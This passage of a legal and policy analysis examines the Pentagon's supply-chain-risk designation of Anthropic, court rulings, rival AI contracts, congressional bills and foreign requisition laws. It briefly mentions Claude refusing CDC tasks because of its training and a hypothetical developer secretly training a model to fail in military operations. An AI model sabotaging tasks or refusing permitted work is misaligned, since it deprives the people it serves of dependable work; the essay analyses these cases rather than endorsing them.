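The majority has some good arguments from the text. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and "extract data" doesn't imply a motive. Congress also left out the word "adversary," which appears in the older definition. But the phrase "any person" shows only that the person creating a risk need not be a foreign enemy, and doesn't specify what that person has to do.

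On that question, Henderson's reading seems better. If "manipulate" means to arrange or control skillfully, the statute describes a risk that somebody will control a product's design to control its function, which is what engineers ordinarily do. It would be odd for Congress to begin with sabotage and malicious code and then add a phrase that covers ordinary engineering. "Deny" also has a narrower meaning in computer security, where an attacker denies a system to its users by making it unavailable.

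*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind. Frazier concedes that legislative history does not decide a case. Many judges now give it little weight, and Justice Elena Kagan has compared citing it to putting extra icing on a frosted cake. Henderson's argument from the list does not depend on legislative history.

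### One set of facts, two courts

Lin and the appeals judges disagreed more about what the facts showed than about what had happened.

The majority, for example, treated the CDC refusals as proof that Anthropic's training could stop Claude from doing government work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stressed that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Both accounts can be true. Anthropic's prompt response did not look like sabotage, so the incident helped it under Section 3252. Under the majority's reading of Section 4713, that response did not matter because the model had still refused. Even so, the incident is weak evidence about the military's version, which Anthropic had adapted to place fewer restrictions on national security customers.

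The courts split similarly over the operation that the executive had questioned. The majority thought the dispute had left commanders unsure of their tools. Lin thought that a supplier who asks questions is not an adversary, and nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department Anthropic had no objection to the use. That assurance should have removed much of the doubt about this operation, but not about future ones, because the executive's question had shown that people inside Anthropic might disagree over where a red line lay. A clearer contract, or a quick way to settle such questions, would have addressed this more directly than excluding the company.

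Both courts also had the same sworn evidence that Anthropic could not access a deployed model. The department had not shown Lin that its tests would miss a tampered replacement model. The majority did not require the department to show this, because it was enough that Anthropic would train the replacement.

The rulings need not conflict on the meaning of the statutes. Katsas wrote that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, and a company can be a manipulator in the majority's sense without being an adversary. On that view, Congress wrote a narrow law in 2010 and a broad one in 2018.

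The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. The First Amendment applies equally under both procurement laws, and Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, based on the same memorandum. Lin found that he was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to a refused contract term. Lin's case also included Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors, which were harder to explain as a response to a contract term. But she found that the Section 3252 designation was itself retaliatory. It is hard to believe that Hegseth made one designation to punish Anthropic for speaking and the other purely for business reasons.

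Neither court has to follow the other. For now, Anthropic keeps its victory over the wider measures, which protects its sales to civilian agencies and its contractors' other work. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of defense systems without Section 3252.

### Which other suppliers could the department exclude?

The majority's reading is easier to judge when applied to suppliers other than Anthropic. The table compares it with Henderson's for four invented companies.

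| Supplier | Majority's definition | Henderson's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A mapping company with a published policy against using its maps for targeting; the software itself blocks nothing | Probably covered if the company controls updates | Not covered |
| An AI developer that accepts "any lawful use" but whose model refuses some tasks because of its training | Covered | Not covered if the developer is open about it |
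| A software company that accepts every term but criticizes defense policy | Criticism alone is not covered | Not covered |
| An AI developer that secretly trains its model to fail in certain operations | Covered | Covered |

The mapping company is a borderline case. Its policy "declines to allow" a use, which is how the majority defined denial, but the company has not changed its product. In Anthropic's case, Katsas could point to training that had stopped Claude from doing things. The department would have to argue that the mapping company might enforce its policy through a later update, which would not be hard, since most software companies send updates. A company that sold printed maps would be safer, because it could not change a map after selling it.

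The second supplier is the most surprising, because it has given the department the contract it wanted. Leading developers commonly train their models to refuse requests such as how to make a nerve agent. If that is manipulation, the suppliers that replaced Anthropic also fit the definition, and Anthropic would fit it even if it had signed. The department would still need to find the exclusion necessary and reject less intrusive measures, but the majority deferred most on those judgments. In practice, the secretary rather than the definition would determine which AI developers the military excludes.

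The critic has better protection. The majority accepted that advocacy is protected speech, and writing an opinion column does not manipulate a product. But any software company controls how its product works, so officials who wanted to exclude a critic could cite that control and leave the criticism out of the file. The critic would then have to prove the real motive, though it would be in a stronger position than Anthropic because the department could not attribute the exclusion to the company's refusal of a contract term.

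The result for the fourth company shows that Henderson's reading would still give the military some protection. It covers American suppliers, as well as sabotage with no foreign government behind it. It would not cover a supplier that is open about its limits, which the department can find by reading the contract and testing the model.

### The industry's alarm and the department's need for reliable tools

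Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that supply-chain-risk labels usually go to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The technology industry worried that an ordinary licensing dispute could now lead to one. Before the ruling, four groups including TechNet and CCIA filed a brief supporting Anthropic (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). In all, fifteen outside briefs supported the company, including ones from retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

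CCIA called the ruling "a troubling precedent" that had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercion. Defense contractors normally negotiate their license terms with the government. If the government can declare a supplier a security threat for refusing its terms, the supplier may accept terms it considers unsafe or decide not to sell to the military at all. CCIA warned in particular about commercial technology firms, which can more easily turn down military work because they have other customers.

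Some contractors may go further than the designation requires. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at Blank Rome, lists eliminating Anthropic's products entirely among the steps contractors should assess. A company that uses Claude in both military and civilian work has to keep the two apart and be able to prove it, and dropping Claude might be cheaper. A cautious contractor could therefore end up obeying Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, even though the ban is unlawful.

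The department argues that a commander needs tools that work, whatever the supplier's motives. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in April that the military needs "full access to Anthropic's models" if it builds them into sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute also argued in its brief that decisions about the conduct of war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public.

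This is a strong argument for refusing to depend on Claude, and it applies even if everyone at Anthropic is honest. But the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Replacing it would not solve the underlying problem, because another developer's model might also refuse a task unexpectedly, and an "any lawful use" clause would not prevent that. The department would learn more about reliability by testing models on the work it wants done.

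The argument also does not show that the department needs this particular law. The department could decline to renew a contract, or require in its purchasing rules that contractors use models without certain restrictions. Those methods would be slower and might leave gaps among subcontractors, which is a fair reason to want something stronger. But they would let the department say openly that it had rejected a supplier's terms, without formally finding that the supplier was a threat to national security.

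### The petition for rehearing

Even before the September ruling, the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic, as Curi (2026) wrote in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. A day after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, commented on the company, Michael said it was still a supply chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Michael was right about the law, because the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the second designation.

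On 13 October Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It repeated its arguments on notice, due process and speech, and claimed that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also complained that it had received less procedural protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations", which under the court's earlier decisions are normally entitled to notice before a designation. The Pentagon declined to comment.

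A majority of the court's active judges must vote to rehear a case, and they seldom do. Morse (2026) nevertheless thinks they probably will here, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are few to base a prediction on, and there is a stronger reason to expect a rehearing. The panel split over a definition that affects every technology supplier to the federal government, and Congress sent all such challenges to the D.C. Circuit, so only the Supreme Court or Congress can change the ruling if the circuit's judges leave it alone.

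The petition was still pending in late November. A decision to rehear the case would not by itself lift the designation, so Claude would stay out of defense contracts unless the judges also suspended Hegseth's order.

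## Use limits written into contracts and statutes

While Anthropic fought its exclusion in court, the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic's competitors. The department needed no special power for this, since a large buyer can often get the terms it wants by choosing among sellers. Anthropic's red lines were part of its own contract, so they did not bind the department when it used another company's model. Similar limits on those models had to come from the new suppliers or from Congress.

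### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth ordered Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, quotes parts of the contract and lists three red lines. The first two, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, match Anthropic's. The third rules out high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring.

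The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes," with some limits. The department may not use them to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control," so the contract requires human control only where another rule already does. The main rule is the department's own Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each strike. Similarly, the limit on high-stakes decisions covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

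The original surveillance clause also mostly restated the law. It required the department to follow the Fourth Amendment and several named statutes and orders, and it ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It did not address Amodei's main objection, which was to surveillance that the law already allows, using records the government buys without a warrant.

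On 2 March the two sides added stronger language that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" with "commercially acquired" personal information. If Amodei was right about current law, this limit goes beyond it. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for data that the department collects incidentally, and a foreign student in Ohio is generally not a "U.S. person". According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

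The amendment is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's January memorandum against usage limits. Three days after excluding Anthropic, the department accepted a limit on buying and analyzing Americans' data. OpenAI says the department agreed because it already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was willing to put that in writing. A defender could add that the clause records the department's own understanding and gives OpenAI no say in operations. Even so, the amendment weakens the claim that the military cannot work under a supplier's limit on surveillance.

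OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in law or policy would not loosen its limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and a government lawyer would probably read that as whatever policy is in force at the time.

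OpenAI relies more heavily on technical controls. It runs the models only in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, and can update its classifiers, which are programs that screen how people use a model. Engineers with security clearances help oversee the work. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the agreement does not provide. That is a good argument about a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon with a working link could in principle get its targets from a model in a data center. Classifiers may also have trouble recognizing mass surveillance, since a request to summarize one person's records looks much the same whether it is the only request or one of a million.

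These controls give OpenAI more power over military users than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov or see what users typed into it, whereas OpenAI can presumably block a request as it arrives. Emil Michael had justified excluding Anthropic by warning that a supplier might disable its model during an operation, and that warning applies more to a cloud service like OpenAI's than it did to Claude Gov. OpenAI also seems to fit the broad definition of a supply chain risk that the D.C. Circuit adopted in September. OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI developer.

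OpenAI believes it could terminate the agreement, "as with any contract", if the department broke it. This may be too confident, because contractors usually have to keep working during a dispute. OpenAI's position would depend on whether its agreement departs from that rule.

### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google's agreement for classified work followed in late April. Google confirmed the deal one day after more than 580 employees signed a letter urging its chief executive to refuse such work, according to The Next Web. The terms allow "any lawful government purpose", which put Google alongside OpenAI and xAI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026).

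The Information, a technology news outlet, reported the agreement's detailed wording, but Reuters could not verify the report. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of it, the parties agree that the system is not meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that it "should not be used" in those ways. But the agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and it requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

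This wording is much weaker than a red line. Lawyers who want to impose a duty normally write "shall not", and "should not" reads more like advice. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the contract would allow mass surveillance as long as people supervised it. Even if a court treated the sentence as binding, the government could argue that the clause on vetoes leaves every lawful use to its own judgment. Google could not rely on its filters either, because it has a duty to help change them. A Google spokesman restated the company's commitment to the principle in nearly the same words as the contract.

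The wording of xAI's earlier agreement for classified work does not appear to be public. The same is true of the agreements with most of the other companies whose models the department had reportedly agreed to use in classified systems by May.

| Limit | Does it restrict lawful uses? | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two red lines, before the dispute | Yes | A monitor that could not block anything |
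| OpenAI on autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | No, it restates existing rules | OpenAI controls them |
| OpenAI on domestic surveillance, as amended on 2 March | Yes, for data the government buys | OpenAI controls them |
| Google on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as reported | Probably not | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

The department therefore got the phrase it wanted from each of these companies, but the contracts differed. OpenAI had some bargaining power because the department was losing Claude that week and wanted a replacement. By late April the department had more choice, which may help explain why Google's reported terms are weaker, though Google may also have asked for less.

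### How far a buyer's conditions can reach

The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called "all lawful use" highly unusual language for such a contract. The department's purchasing rules lend this some support, since the department normally buys commercial software under the seller's public license, unless that license conflicts with procurement law or does not meet the department's needs. Hegseth's memorandum in effect declared that no license with limits on lawful use meets the department's needs. The department can decide that as a buyer, but the Constitution restricts what a government can demand in return for its money.

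The Supreme Court took a permissive view of such conditions in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), unanimously upholding a law that tied universities' federal funding to equal access for military recruiters at their law schools. The Court reasoned that Congress could have used its power to raise armies to order universities to admit recruiters, so it could certainly make access a condition of funding. The law also regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech, leaving professors free to denounce the military's policies while recruiters were on campus.

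*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) limited the conditions the government can attach to funding. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV abroad if they did not spend it on promoting prostitution and adopted a policy explicitly opposing it. Some groups objected to the required policy because they worked with prostitutes and did not want to alienate them. The Supreme Court struck down the policy requirement six to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a program pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. He acknowledged that the line is not always clear. This requirement reached outside the program because a group could not profess the government's belief while spending federal money and then abandon it on its own time. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the government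 could reasonably choose partners who shared its aims.

Both decisions would permit an "any lawful use" clause in a defense contract. The clause determines what the department can do with a model it is paying for, and the developer can still sell the same model to everyone else with restrictions and argue in public that some lawful uses are wrong. A company might claim that the clause makes it endorse those uses, but the law schools made a similar argument about recruiters and lost.

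The answer would change if the department tried to control the rest of the company's business, for example by buying only from developers that had renounced usage limits for all customers or had declared autonomous weapons safe. The required declaration would closely resemble the policy on prostitution in the 2013 decision. That decision would help less against the demand to drop usage limits, which concerns conduct more than speech, though a company that regards its usage policy as a public statement of values would have a fair argument. The department also cannot end a contract merely because the supplier criticized the department. The Supreme Court established that protection for contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a trash hauler who had criticized county officials.

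A condition about training is harder to classify. If a developer has only one model, a demand to remove a trained refusal would change the product for every customer, not just the military. A separate government version, such as Claude Gov, limits the change to the government program, so a developer that builds one makes the government's condition easier to defend.

Congress wrote the condition in *FAIR* after public debate, while Hegseth wrote his as a cabinet secretary. The difference probably doesn't matter constitutionally for a purchasing term. But because Hegseth's clause rests on a memorandum, a later secretary could withdraw it with another, and Congress could forbid it.

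### Bills on autonomous weapons and surveillance

Members of Congress introduced at least six bills on military AI between March and July 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the first on 17 March. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), from her office, describes bans on firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, on using AI to spy on Americans, and on using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

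The bill's text is looser than that description. According to Responsible Statecraft, it forbids using autonomous weapons to kill "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which is close to the existing directive, and it bans spying on people in the United States without a legal reason. In a story that Newswav carried, the Pentagon responded that it already complied. If so, the bill would change little for the department now, but it would stop a later secretary from dropping these limits.

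Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June, is more detailed. Her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026) lists bans on mass domestic surveillance, "offensive" fully autonomous weapons, and using AI to target or launch nuclear weapons. The bill itself, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also require a senior official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve AI for lethal targeting and other high-consequence uses before the military deploys it. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice, but in extraordinary circumstances the secretary could instead notify it within 48 hours after deployment.

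The definitions in Gillibrand's bill address problems that Anthropic and the department could not resolve. One covers "local defense" of a particular area or valuable asset, and another covers targets that are military objects rather than people. These look designed to allow defensive systems that shoot down missiles, the kind of case Michael used against Anthropic's red line. On surveillance, the bill defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to map a person's habits, movements and associations. This is very similar to what Amodei fears a model could do by assembling scattered records into a picture of someone's life.

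Other bills focus on weapons. Senator Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) covers systems that use AI to "prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", so it would apply even to software that only advises a human. It would also make particular people accountable for each system. Senator Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026) would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. In the House, Representative Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) would require human oversight of any use of force involving such weapons, with some exceptions.

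The bill that made the most progress came from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted most of its language, and much of Kelly's, into the committee's version of the annual defense bill. Slotkin had said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* that only provisions with support from both parties get into that version.

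The committee's text would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and, for the first time, define what a system needs to meet it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The text would also put the directive's review process into law and, according to Breaking Defense (2026), set up a central record of incidents. It would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" but not from choosing nuclear targets. Gillibrand's bill would ban both.

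The committee did not adopt Anthropic's red lines. Its text directs the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology and allows lethal autonomous weapons that meet its standards. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. The text also relies heavily on the department to check itself. Senator Coons's office (2026) published a bill that would require the under secretary for research and engineering, a post Michael held in 2026, to verify a weapon's design before development begins. The department's independent testing office would judge whether systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

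A House Armed Services subcommittee was also concerned with software that advises commanders, which it described as systems for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The House Armed Services Committee listed an update of policy on autonomous systems in the subcommittee's draft, directly after a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

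No known bill would stop the department from designating American companies as supply chain risks. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's defense bill, has sections on supply chain risk information and on competition in buying AI, but their headings do not suggest a limit on designations. Congress could write a short bill amending Section 4713 to cover only hidden or deceptive acts, which is how Judge Henderson read the law in her dissent. Suppliers that state their use limits openly would then be safe from designation, but they could still lose the contract.

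None of the weapons or surveillance proposals had become law by early December. On 23 July, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its defense bill (BillTrack50, 2026), and Congress had yet to pass a final version.

### Should Congress draw the lines?

Rozenshtein argues that Congress, not the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI. He thinks that if Congress had already set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and Hegseth would never have threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Slotkin similarly told Pentagon nominees at a hearing that the lack of any law was "not your fault" but Congress's.

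The argument for setting limits by statute should appeal to both sides of the dispute. The department objects to rules written by people nobody elected, an objection that would not apply to Congress. Anthropic wants the limits to hold, and a statute would bind the department whichever model it bought. Legislators can also hear from commanders and intelligence officers in classified sessions before deciding, which a company drafting its usage policy cannot do. Congress can fund inspectors to check whether the military complies.

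The obvious objection is that Congress is slow. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to answer, while Slotkin's bill had not become law almost nine months after she introduced it. Meanwhile, the military will adopt new models and find new uses for them, including some that no bill mentions. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for "robust guardrails" in the defense bill.

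However, the previous year's defense act already contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. They included a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced systems and a standard way to assess the models the department uses. Many aimed to speed up adoption. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called it "misleading" to suggest that the 2026 proposals would prohibit the military's use of AI. The greater risk for Anthropic's supporters may therefore be that Congress acts and, through a fair process, chooses weaker limits than theirs.

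A vendor's limit can apply until a legislature sets one. This was roughly Anthropic's position, and it is reasonable as long as the department can buy from another vendor. It becomes harder to defend if only one company has an adequate model, because its temporary limit would then have the effect of a law that no legislature had passed.

### Which limits last

| Limit | Change of vendor | Change of administration | Compulsory order |
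|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Ends, unless the new vendor obtains the same term | Lasts until the contract ends or the parties change it | Uncertain if the government orders the model without the term |
| Trained-in refusal | Leaves with the model; the replacement may have its own | Lasts until a new version changes it | Survives an order for the existing model, but not successful retraining |
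| Statute | Survives | Survives unless Congress repeals it, though officials may read it narrowly | Survives |

Limits written into a contract are the easiest to lose. The department could escape Anthropic's red lines by using other models, without having to defeat them in court. A new administration could also let a contract expire, or end it early under the termination rights that the government usually keeps. Change can also favor the company, since an administration that wanted Claude back could quickly accept both red lines.

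A refusal trained into a model is harder for a government to get around without the developer's cooperation. It would remain if officials copied the weights, whereas OpenAI's cloud controls would not. But developers often release new versions and could remove the refusal from any of them, by choice or under pressure. The D.C. Circuit's September decision added to that pressure by treating trained restrictions as a ground for excluding a supplier.

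Of the three, only a statute limits the government directly. An order under the Defense Production Act can force a company to supply a model, but it does not let the department use that model for something another law forbids. Hegseth wrote the "any lawful use" clause to free the military from its suppliers' limits, but a new ban from Congress would apply in every contract with that clause, because the banned use would no longer be lawful.

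A statute still needs someone to enforce it. A company that discovers a breach of its contract can complain as a party to that contract, but people who suspect that the military is watching them often cannot sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court required challengers to show that surveillance of them was at least "certainly impending", which is nearly impossible to prove when the program is secret. Enforcement of a ban on AI surveillance would therefore depend mostly on inspectors, congressional committees and officials willing to report violations, unless Congress also gave someone the right to see the records.

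## Compulsion powers in France, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

American law leaves it unclear whether the government could make an AI developer supply a model on the government's own terms. French law is much clearer because parliament rewrote its requisition rules in 2023 to cover any person, property or service. The European Union's emergency law of 2024, by contrast, lets a company refuse. Britain and China both have broad powers. Most of them depend on a war, a serious emergency or a formal mobilization, but China's intelligence law does not.

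If a developer based in one of these places declined a military use of its model, could the state order it to supply the model anyway, order it to change the model, or take a copy? None of these laws mentions AI models, so every answer involves some inference.

| | France: Defense Code | EU: emergency act of 2024 | UK: prerogative and Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | China: mobilization law of 2010 | China: intelligence law of 2017 |
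|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or foreseeable threat to the nation, or an urgent defense need | An emergency in the EU's single market and a severe shortage of listed goods | Prerogative: war or a similar emergency. Act: an emergency, including war or terrorism, that threatens serious damage | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security, then a decision to mobilize | Intelligence work; no emergency needed |
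| Who decides | The Council of Ministers, or the prime minister in urgent cases | The European Commission, after member states activate emergency mode | Ministers, usually in the monarch's name | The legislature's standing committee; local governments then requisition | Intelligence agencies, including the military's |
| Services and software | Any service or property | Goods only | Property; the Act also allows orders to perform a function | Facilities, equipment, sites and materials, plus duties of production and service | "Support, assistance and cooperation" |
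| Compensation | The normal price for usual services, otherwise direct costs; also damage | A fair price, including lost opportunities | Prerogative: due for property taken. Act: optional | Direct economic losses | Property losses |
| Penalty for refusal | Up to five years in prison and €500,000 | None | Act: up to three months in prison, or a fine | Enforcement and a fine; prison in wartime | For obstruction, up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution |
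| Route to a court | Administrative courts | EU Court of Justice | Judicial review | Administrative lawsuit, but not against acts of state | None in the law itself, only a complaint |

### France

The 2023 law, in the text published by the French Sénat, creates two routes to a requisition. The Council of Ministers, which the president chairs, can order one to counter a threat to France's population, territory, institutions or essential activities, or to honor its defense commitments abroad. In an urgent case, the prime minister can order one alone if national defense interests justify it, even without a threat to the nation. *L'indispensable réforme des réquisitions du Code de la défense* (Dupont, 2024) cites an example from the parliamentary debates, the recovery of a military aircraft lost at sea.

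Both routes apply to any company headquartered in France. The company must put all its staff and property at the state's disposal and perform the services the state demands. The text therefore allows the state to order a French developer to provide access to its model. The state could not use this law against Anthropic's American parent company, but it could use it against a subsidiary with its own headquarters in France.

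The requisition order would probably override the developer's usage policy, because the order specifies what the company must do and how. This is an inference, since no French court appears to have ruled on a supplier's limits on use.

The state could probably order retraining too, because retraining is a service. It can also requisition individuals according to their professional or technical skills, including engineers who have resigned. An engineer who ignored such an order could face the same five years in prison as an executive. For a company, general French criminal law multiplies the maximum fine by five, to €2.5 million.

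The French state could probably demand a copy of the model weights, because the requisition law covers any property and French law recognizes intangible property such as copyright. But a requisition must end as soon as it is no longer necessary, and a court might rule that the state must then delete its copy. Parliament wrote separate, more precise rules for satellites. According to Dupont, they let the state take temporary control of one.

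The developer's best defense would be that a requisition must be strictly proportionate and that the state can order one only if it has no other adequate means available in time. This would be a serious obstacle for the state in a dispute like Anthropic's. Pete Hegseth wanted the same clause in every AI contract, which is a purchasing policy and not an urgent operation, and other developers were willing to sell. A French minister would have to show that those developers' models were not good enough. The state must also normally seek an agreement first, but this condition is easy to meet when a developer refuses on principle.

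If the developer usually sells the service, the state pays its normal commercial price. For anything else, it pays only direct and certain material costs. Retraining a model for the military would probably be paid for this way. The state must also compensate the developer for direct and certain material damage, but a developer would struggle to prove that the requisition caused a customer to leave a year later.

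A company could ask the administrative courts to suspend an order, and in urgent cases involving fundamental freedoms a judge should rule within 48 hours. The 2023 reform also moved compensation disputes to those courts, as the Conseil d'État noted in its advisory opinion on the bill. Officials have reason to be cautious personally, because ordering an illegal requisition is a crime.

France has a milder power over companies that already hold a defense contract. The state can make them put that work ahead of most other commitments and can change the delivery date, whatever the contract provides. The provision allows no change to any other term, so a contractual limit on use would presumably remain. The state would need a requisition or a new agreement to remove it.

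The Assemblée nationale and Sénat's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) now lets the government place a commissioner in a company that has a defense contract. The commissioner can attend board meetings and check whether the company's strategy will let it meet the state's needs over time. The law gives the commissioner no power to change a usage policy, but the government could learn of a new usage restriction before the company announced it.

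French governments have rarely used requisition for national needs. Dupont lists five decrees between 1961 and 2022 that authorised requisitions, including those of airlines, shipping crews and firefighting helicopters. In 1991 the government requisitioned Air France's services during the Gulf War, but it chartered most of the flights instead, so very few took place under the order. There is no documented requisition of a software or AI company. The armed forces ministry has been able to get AI models by contract, through a framework agreement with Mistral AI, the leading French developer, announced in January 2026.

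### The European Union

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) followed the shortages of the COVID-19 pandemic, when member states blocked each other's supplies. A company can refuse the Act's "priority-rated requests" without giving a reason, whereas a supplier must normally accept the similarly named American rated orders. The European Commission has to tell the company explicitly that it "remains free to refuse that request".

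The Commission can ask a company to prioritise an order only after the Council, which represents the member states, has activated an emergency mode and listed the goods that matter in the crisis. There must also be a severe and persistent shortage that other measures cannot solve. If the company accepts, the Commission issues a binding act with quantities and deadlines, and the order takes priority over the company's other obligations. The company is protected from claims for breach of contracts governed by a member state's law. If it breaks its promise deliberately or through gross negligence, the Commission can fine it up to €100,000, or €25,000 if it is a small or medium-sized business. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

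Under this Act, therefore, the Commission cannot force a developer to supply a model, change it or hand over a copy. Priority-rated requests also cover only goods, and access to a model over the internet is a service. A copy of the weights might count as a good, since the Court of Justice held in 2021 that supplying software with a perpetual license can be a "sale of goods" under the EU's rules on commercial agents. Whether it counts would matter only if the developer wanted to accept a request.

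The Act excludes defense-related products and leaves national security to the member states, so Mistral can refuse a request from the European Commission and still receive a requisition order from the French government. A later EU law on defense supplies, the *EDIP Regulation* (2025), entered into force on 30 December 2025, according to Gleiss Lutz's *EDIP takes force*. Another law firm, Heuking (2026), describes the regulation's crisis rules as covering both defense products and other products relevant to a crisis. The right to refuse in the 2024 Act may not apply under those rules.

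There is no documented priority-rated request to a software or AI company. The 2024 Act has applied only since May 2026.

### The United Kingdom

British ministers can requisition some property under the royal prerogative, which lets them act in the monarch's name without a statute. In 1982 the government used it to take over merchant ships, including the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2*, for the Falklands War.

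The courts have limited this power in two ways. In 1916 the government took over a London hotel for military staff and claimed that the owners had no legal right to payment. The House of Lords, then the highest court, disagreed in *Attorney-General v. De Keyser's Royal Hotel, Ltd* (1920). It held that neither the prerogative nor statute allowed the Crown to occupy land or buildings for defense administration without paying. It also held that when Parliament has regulated a power by statute, ministers must follow the statute and cannot rely on a less restrictive prerogative instead. Justice Jackson's reasoning in the American steel case three decades later was similar.

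In 1942 British forces blew up the Burmah Oil Company's installations near Rangoon to keep the oil from the Japanese troops who occupied the city the next day. In *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords ruled by three votes to two that the government owed the company compensation. The majority distinguished this deliberate destruction from damage during battle, for which the government would owe nothing.

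Burmah Oil never benefited from this ruling, because Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965, which also applied retroactively. The Act abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war or in contemplation of one. The US Congress could not deny compensation to an owner whose property the government had taken, because the Fifth Amendment guarantees just compensation.

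The 1965 Act covers only damage and destruction, so an owner whose property the Crown takes for use still has a claim under the older cases. A developer would argue that copying its weights is a taking for use, since the government would want to run the model. The government might answer that the developer still has the original and has lost nothing. No British court has decided this question or whether the prerogative applies to model weights. The prerogative's known modern uses involve physical things such as ships and buildings, so they offer little support for ordering a company to retrain software.

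The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers wider powers in an emergency. They can make regulations that requisition property "with or without compensation" or require a person or body to perform a function. Ministers could probably use these regulations to order access to a model or take a copy, and perhaps to order retraining, though the Act does not mention software. The powers apply only in an emergency, such as a war that threatens serious damage to the country's security, so a peacetime dispute over contract terms would not qualify. Ministers would also need a good reason why existing law was not enough.

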